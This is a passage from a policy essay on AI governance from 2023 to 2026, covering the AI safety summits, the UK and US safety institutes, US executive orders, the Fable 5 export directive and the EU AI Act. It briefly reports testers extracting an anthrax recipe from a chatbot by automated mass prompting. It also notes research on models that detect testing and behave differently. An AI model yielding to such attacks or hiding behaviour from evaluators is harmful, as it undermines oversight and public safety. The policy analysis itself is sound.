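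South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, which were left to take up the most ambitious ideas from Bletchley. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists these ideas as matters for later discussion. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need the force of law. Someone suggested that governments might presume a sufficiently capable model to be dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or wanted an infallible off-switch for any AI that runs critical infrastructure.

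These are close to the measures that a worried planner in 2022 might have wanted from governments but not expected anyone to discuss. The participants also spoke of a "narrow window" for decisive action. It is hard to say whether better preparation would have got any of the measures adopted. A first meeting that had to satisfy the United States, China and India was unlikely to produce binding rules, but a smaller group of governments might have taken up a finished proposal at home.

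### The complaint about distant risks

Critics thought the summit had chosen the wrong subject. Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argued in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the term "AI safety" referred as much to a well-funded and well-connected community as to an idea. He accepted that AI should be safe, but worried that politicians who treated every problem as a safety problem would end up with audits, technical standards and reporting requirements, while companies went on collecting people's data and weakening their position at work.

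Chen drew a parallel with the Truman administration, which tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by declaring a right to safety. Following the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he argued that reformers then focused on making the police more professional, which left them little room to challenge what the police did.

The organisers replied that work on frontier models and work on existing harms are "not mutually exclusive". Their summary of the summit records that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. In a speech on the first day, Harris also called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk".

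The organisers were right in principle, and survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that the public can worry about immediate harms and existential risks at once. But it also matters where the money and staff went. The summit produced an £80 million programme on AI for development, working mainly with African institutions, while the testing agreement, the scientific report and the new institutes all dealt chiefly with the most advanced models. The British institute's remit originally ran from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control, but the social harms were dropped after 15 months.

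Critics also complained that the summit gave large companies too much influence. The organisers had a weaker answer to this complaint, because the testing plan depended on those companies' goodwill.

### How an institute tests a model

An AI safety institute first needs access to models, and no British law requires companies to give it. In June 2023 Sunak told a technology conference that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access", though his officials were still working out what that meant.

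Officials first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask too. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. TIME described this as an early lesson in who held the power.

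Testing on a company's own computers also created a risk that staff would watch the tests and adjust the model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies would not log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, testers would ask about a harmless one that required the same skills.

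The testers check whether a model can help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They also measure how well it can act on its own over many steps, how easily it can change people's beliefs, and how hard it is to get past its safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a session in which four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually gave them a recipe after they used a program to send it thousands of prompts.

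The institute sends its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks the models' safeguards, told the newspaper that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". This claim is plausible, but outsiders can rarely check it because the institute often keeps its results private and does not disclose whether the company acted on them.

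The British institute has become more open over time. When it published its first results in May 2024, it would not name the models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings within six days of the announcement.

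No test of this kind can certify that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation was "not strong enough" to rule out all risks, and that only the companies could run some of the necessary experiments. Companies also don't tell the institute how they train their best models. The institute can find a danger and warn people, but can't stop a release.

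By January 2025, the British institute had £100 million in public funding and had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. Within two years of its founding it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Star put its staff at roughly 100 in May 2026 and its government funding at £360 million. That sum presumably covers several years, since the institute gives its budget as £66 million a year. The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, although most of the leading companies are in the United States.

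### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a written policy on how it will deal with severe risks from its models, before the Paris summit of February 2025. The company decides in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, tests its models against that threshold, and explains how it will keep their risk below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

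Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Bengio was glad so many companies had signed and particularly welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but thought governments would have to back it with regulation. The law firm Freshfields found it especially significant that both Chinese and American companies had taken part.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has the best published count of which companies kept the promise. It checks which of the companies that agreed to the commitments have published a policy for evaluating and managing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 20 companies, including four that joined after Seoul, and reports that 12 of the 20 have published such a policy.

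So 60% of the companies did what they had promised, but the summit could have prompted at most nine of the 12 policies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it began. The other companies on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page are Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. None of the 12 companies is Chinese.

METR's count also covers only the promise that is easiest to check. A company can publish a vague policy, or a good one that it ignores, and still appear on the list. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper from the British institute by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, sets out what a good framework should contain, from identifying risks to assigning responsibility inside the company. Outsiders can compare a company's policy with that description, but they would still find it hard to tell whether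 the company had crossed its own threshold, since the company chooses the threshold and usually runs the tests.

### New names

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. That autumn Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as a sign that the focus on national security would last.

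The change was real for people who worried about bias, so Chen's complaint was partly right, but for people who worried about catastrophe it was mostly a change of name. The AI Security Institute still studies whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects, and in May it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. This work concerns loss of control, which a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded.

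The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute's testing still grew. In 2024 it had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and officials confirmed that they had renegotiated the two older ones to fit Trump's policies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

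The center lost independence. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August the center had stopped publishing its safety reports, and members of Congress were asking why. The administration then renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money.

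The center still works with companies on new tests. In October its partner Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the company found models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. So the American center still works on much of its old subject and has more companies to test, but it has much less control over what the public learns.

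Neither institute ever had legal power over companies, and the British one turned out to depend on Washington as well as on the companies. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York that week, proposing that the institute play a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

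Anthropic had already declined to share its newest model, Mythos 5.1, with any organisation outside the United States. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

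A law could require companies to give the institute access to models they sell in Britain. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI developers. When Narayan set out new plans in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Karnofsky had imagined an agency that governments and companies would heed because it was competent and well respected, but the British institute was both and still could not get access to Mythos 5.1.

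## The US executive order of 2023 and its rescission

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies that work for him. Congress does not vote on it, so it must rest on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing law. Biden's order was 36 pages long and covered civil rights, privacy, jobs, competition and the government's own use of AI. A few pages dealt with the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

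### What companies had to report

For frontier models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. He gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from every company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to.

The definition in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) covered models with broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters. They also had to be very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they were. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The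 last example is close to what alignment researchers were worrying about in 2022. Models were covered even if the company added safeguards that made them refuse dangerous requests.

Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planning to train, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from attackers. They also had to report how their models did in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on such tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

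Biden did not order anyone to run these tests in the meantime, so a company that had run none had no results to report. He also did not give the Commerce Department power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Officials would have learned from the reports what was coming, but they would have needed some other law to act on any objections.

A separate part of the order covered foreign developers who rented American computers. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents wide powers over foreign transactions once they have declared a national emergency, as President Obama had done over cyberattacks in 2015. The reporting requirement was close to Karnofsky's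 suggestion that governments gather intelligence on AI capabilities abroad.

### Comparing a training run with the threshold

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before a model exists, because nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. Biden therefore added a compute threshold, which applied the reporting rule to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These numbers were to hold until the Commerce Department chose better criteria.

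A company can estimate before training whether a model will cross the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a little under half the threshold. If the company doubles both the parameters and the text for its next model, the total rises fourfold to 1.8 × 10²⁶, and it has to report. A biological model with 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which is over the lower threshold.

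The order required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power if its machines had fast enough connections between them and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. Officials would have learned about almost any site that could quickly produce a reportable model, whether or not its owner planned to train one.

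A compute threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it measures how much computation went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. A company that learns to get the same abilities from less computation is no longer covered. To address this, Biden's order had the Commerce Department update the criteria regularly, which would work only as long as the department was willing to do it.

### Finished and unfinished work

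Agencies did most of what Biden had asked of them in the first year. On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that they had completed every action due by then, more than a hundred. The White House did the counting itself, and it counted a published report the same as a binding requirement. By January 2024, the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to demand information from developers. NIST published its guidance on generative AI that July, and the Department of Homeland Security had by then set up an advisory board on AI safety.

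The permanent rules took longer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed its regulation on foreign customers of cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), released on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then have sent them further questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but counted only clusters with connections three times as fast as the order had specified. Neither regulation was final when Biden left office.

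One of the order's most ambitious tasks, making AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure compulsory, barely had time to begin. Biden wanted Homeland Security to work NIST's advice on AI risks into its guidelines for power grids, hospitals and other such infrastructure. Officials then had 240 days to take steps towards making all or part of them compulsory. Even if everyone had met the deadlines, those steps would have been due just before Christmas 2024, seven weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. No such mandate was in force when he took office.

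### One line in a list of 78

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a few hours into his second term. It was the 59th of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). To justify the whole list, Trump wrote that the previous administration had filled the government with "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", and he named diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". He mentioned AI only when listing the title of Biden's order.

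The Republican platform of July 2024 had been more specific. It promised to repeal the order, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI development. The second complaint had some basis in the text. Biden had made equity and civil rights one of the order's eight principles and cited his earlier order on racial equity, which Trump revoked on the same day as the AI order. The reporting requirements for frontier models were unrelated to equity and civil rights, but they were in the same document. An order limited to frontier models might have given Republicans less reason to object, though Trump revoked so many orders that day that he might well have revoked it too.

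The complaint about innovation was weaker for frontier models. Only a handful of companies could afford to train a model above the threshold, and they had to report information they mostly had already. Supporters of the order also objected that revoking it took away the government's right to know what those companies were building. Conservatives had a better legal argument. Congress had written the Defense Production Act to keep factories supplying the armed forces, and it was doubtful that the act covered routine supervision of software companies.

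Trump could rescind the order in a day because a president can withdraw a predecessor's instructions to agencies. A final regulation is harder to remove, since an agency usually has to propose the repeal, invite comments and defend its reasons in court. Repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule in early 2024, the new administration would probably have needed months to repeal it. A rule finished late in 2024 would have been easier to remove, because Congress can annul recent regulations by simple majorities, and Republicans controlled both houses from January 2025.

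Karnofsky had advised governments against acting early partly because he thought they found it very hard to drop rules that no longer made sense. This rule lasted less than 15 months and was rescinded for reasons that had little to do with whether it made sense. His worry applies much more to statutes than to executive orders. With a draft reporting rule ready in October 2023, officials could have put a regulation in place before the election, but hardly anyone had been working on one in 2022.

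### The replacement order and the Action Plan

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a new order that made it national policy to sustain and strengthen American dominance in AI. He told his advisers to write an action plan for doing so and to "immediately review" everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. In Karnofsky's terms, this was the competition frame with very little of the caution frame left. Vice President Vance took the same position in Paris the following month.

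The action plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, was less one-sided than the order. Most of its 90 or so recommendations aimed to speed up construction of data centres and power plants, reduce regulation, and export American AI to allies. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But it included safety measures that no one would have expected from the revocation alone. It called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, fund research on how models work inside and how to control them, and require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Biden had also ordered work on DNA screening.

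Other parts of Biden's policy also outlived his order. The AI Safety Institute survived under new names and kept testing models before their release. Companies could still use NIST's guidance, which had always been voluntary. Trump told the speaker of the House in March 2025 that the cyber emergency behind the rules for cloud companies "remains in effect", which meant a later president could use it again. California's legislators had borrowed the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations for SB 1047. But the federal duty to report, the only mandatory part of the policy on frontier models, disappeared.

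### The order of June 2026

For the next year the White House did little to supervise frontier models. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and gave it only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences first. Within two months Trump had signed his own order on the most capable models.

*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the final text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. One change that mattered a good deal to the companies was how long the government could have a new model before other trusted partners received it. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some people in the industry wanted 14, and Trump settled on 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

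*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is much shorter than Biden's order and mainly concerns cybersecurity. In it, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. For frontier models, he chose almost the opposite design from Biden's.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
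|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ for biological data | Over a classified level of skill in cybersecurity |
| Who sets the level | Secretary of commerce | Director of the National Security Agency |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Compulsory | Yes | No |

Trump's version has two advantages. Officials can learn more from using a model than from reading a company's report on it, and a threshold based on ability still works if companies learn to train good models with less computation. But the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check it, and it does not cover biological weapons or models that evade human control. Trump also specified that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

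### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. It shut both models down for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the directive as unprecedented.

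The Commerce Department used export controls, the same kind of law that the United States had applied to chips for China in 2022. Under these rules, giving a foreigner access to a technology inside the United States counts as exporting it. The letter that ended the restrictions, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for such access. So for almost three weeks the government required a licence for a frontier model. Trump's promise not to create a licensing requirement covered only what officials did under one section of his June order, and export law already existed.

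The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the export controls. The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details, and that the one method it had seen demonstrated had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. The government could have settled the question by publishing its evidence, but its account stayed vague.

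Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had also turned down requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Outsiders cannot tell how much this history influenced the decision because the process had no published criteria.

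The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

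In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It had already said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process set out in law, so its objection was to how officials had used that power.

Karnofsky's imaginary company, Magma, could decide for itself how long to hold a model back. In June 2026 a government directive took that decision away from a real company in Magma's position in one evening, although Congress had passed no law on the subject. A planner who correctly expected no legislation would still have been unprepared. The directive also did little for the kind of safety Karnofsky had in mind. The government issued it over fears of foreign misuse and did not suggest that Fable 5 might escape human control.

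### The framework, the accord and the task force

In early August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary testing framework Trump ordered in June, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still not public. Companies could apparently discuss it at the White House, but outsiders could not tell what the companies had agreed to test or what would happen if a model did badly.

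That was two days before Dario Amodei called for slower development and Altman and Musk agreed. Trump's first answer was fairly mild. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he called the danger a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reported that he also claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies and boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. After June, this claim had some substance. He opposed rules that would bind the government as well as the companies, but was quite willing to intervene case by case.

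David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He had a point, since no law requires a company to train its next model. But a company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival overtake it, which is why Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination.

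At the end of September Trump brought the heads of AI companies to the White House, where they signed an accord to police themselves. He called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). On 29 September he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026).

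Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator, has no background in technology. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, his group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them, so the report is due around the end of January 2027. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. Karnofsky's cautious planners had worried about this reasoning because a rival government can use it too.

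In early October Trump was still resisting tighter regulation. He argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI, AFP reported. Neither the accord nor the testing framework legally binds companies, and a future president could drop both as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

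## The EU AI Act

Europe took the slower route of passing a statute. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so a planner in 2022 could already see that Europe was working on AI regulation. The two bodies that had to approve the proposal were already amending it. These were the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote. A planner who held politics fixed by assuming there would be no AI law, because none was in force yet, was ignoring this pending legislation.

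That planner would still have found little in the proposal about transformative AI. The Commission sorted uses of AI by risk, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). It wanted to ban a few uses, such as "social scoring" by governments and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. For high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, assisting surgeons and evaluating evidence for the police, it proposed requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. It left spam filters, video games and the vast majority of other systems alone.

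This scheme does not fit a model that has no single intended use. A language model can write a poem, screen job applications or explain a chemical reaction, and the company that trains it may not know which of these its customers will want. The proposal did not specifically require that company to check the model for dangerous abilities.

### How general-purpose models entered the text

National governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the chair drafts compromises. In November 2021 Slovenia proposed leaving general-purpose AI (GPAI) out of the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces Slovenia's reasoning that such a system has no "intended purpose", so selling one should not trigger any duties. Six months later France held the chair and proposed instead to give some duties to developers whose general-purpose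 systems might end up in high-risk products, as described in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

EU governments adopted a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), they agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI. They left the Commission to work out how in later detailed rules, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

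ChatGPT made it hard to postpone the question. Volpicelli (2023) reported in Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that the chatbot was making European rulemakers rethink their plan. Two German members of the Parliament had given speeches drafted by ChatGPT, to argue that it should be reined in. In March 2023 the two members in charge of the bill, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, proposed to their colleagues new duties on general-purpose AI. Tudorache told Table.Media (*AI rapporteur*, 2023) that he expected the governments to reconsider as well, since "the reality has changed since the fall".

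On 14 June the Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that included rules on foundation models. The Parliament used this term for models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks (Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*).

Some doubted that ChatGPT had changed so much. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* pointed out that governments had been debating such systems before its release, and warned politicians against rewriting the law after every burst of hype. Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* reported that some experts complained that, when work on the Act began, they had recommended it cover systems with many uses.

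Some rule on general-purpose AI would probably have passed anyway. But the Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022 based the duties on the chance that a model would be used in a high-risk product. The idea that a very capable model might be dangerous regardless of what anyone built with it entered the negotiations in 2023. A planner following the negotiations in 2022 could have seen that the approach to general-purpose AI was unsettled, but not what the outcome would be.

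### The objection from Paris, Berlin and Rome

By mid-November 2023 Spain, which then held the Council presidency, had proposed a two-tier compromise, described in Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*. Basic transparency requirements would apply to all foundation models, and further requirements to those used at large scale. On 18 November, just over two weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing the compromise. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called this a U-turn. It certainly was one for France, which had brought general-purpose AI into the text the year before. France and Germany now also had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had both lobbied against strict rules.

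The three governments argued that the danger comes from how people use AI systems rather than from the technology itself, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" and wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do and where it fails, and a European body might check them. Violations would carry no penalties at first. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide".

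The argument about applications is a good one for exam scoring or hiring, where the same model can be harmless in one product and unfair in another, and the company selling the product knows best how people will use it. The argument is poor when applied to the dangers that all three governments had just acknowledged at Bletchley. A model that can help someone make a weapon, or can evade its developer's control, is dangerous before anyone builds a product with it, and a customer who had no part in training it is badly placed to fix the problem.

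The complaint about untested norms was stronger, because nobody had reliable tests for dangerous abilities in 2023, and the British institute's chief scientist was still saying so in 2025. But that is a reason to write flexible rules and revise them rather than have no rules.

The negotiators did roughly that. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to national governments dated 28 November, proposed binding duties for developers but let them comply by following codes of practice that the Commission would approve. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, would count as highly capable. Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) lowered the figure to 10²⁵. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December.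 It regulated models, which the three governments had opposed, but gave them much of what they wanted in how it did so.

The draft of 6 December also listed dangers to watch for, including models that copy themselves or train other models and, in the exact words of the Bletchley declaration, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase had committed nobody to anything at Bletchley, but five weeks later negotiators were using it to explain duties that companies could be fined for neglecting. The passage is in one of the final Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose and guide how courts read it.

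### What developers have to do

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products.

Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. A developer that releases a model openly, with its weights, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

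The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that could come from the most advanced models, for example to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. It classifies a model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds what the most advanced models can do. The standard therefore rises as models improve. Since a company cannot easily apply that definition to a model it is still training, the legislators added a presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, so a model trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations is well above the European threshold but would have been below the American one.

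A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold without a new statute. These powers partly make up for the weakness of counting operations, but only if officials notice a dangerous model below the threshold in time.

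The developer of a model with systemic risk must also

- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess the systemic risks it poses in the EU and reduce them;
- report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

The Act requires companies to run tests and address what they find, whereas Biden's order only required them to report the results of any tests they had run. Like the order, the Act does not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

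### The code of practice

The Act does not explain how to evaluate a model or how much risk is too much. It leaves both questions to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began.

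The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it promises to write a safety framework, much as sixteen companies had promised in Seoul a year earlier, and to report to the Commission's AI Office. A company that broke its Seoul promise risked some embarrassment. Signing the European code is also voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory, so a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

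OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and was still not on the list of signatories a year later, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone who broke the rules. Its officials held what they called technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explained how they assessed risks and officials suggested improvements. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission, 2026) describes these talks as the Commission's first choice even after it gained the power to fine.

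### The Digital Omnibus

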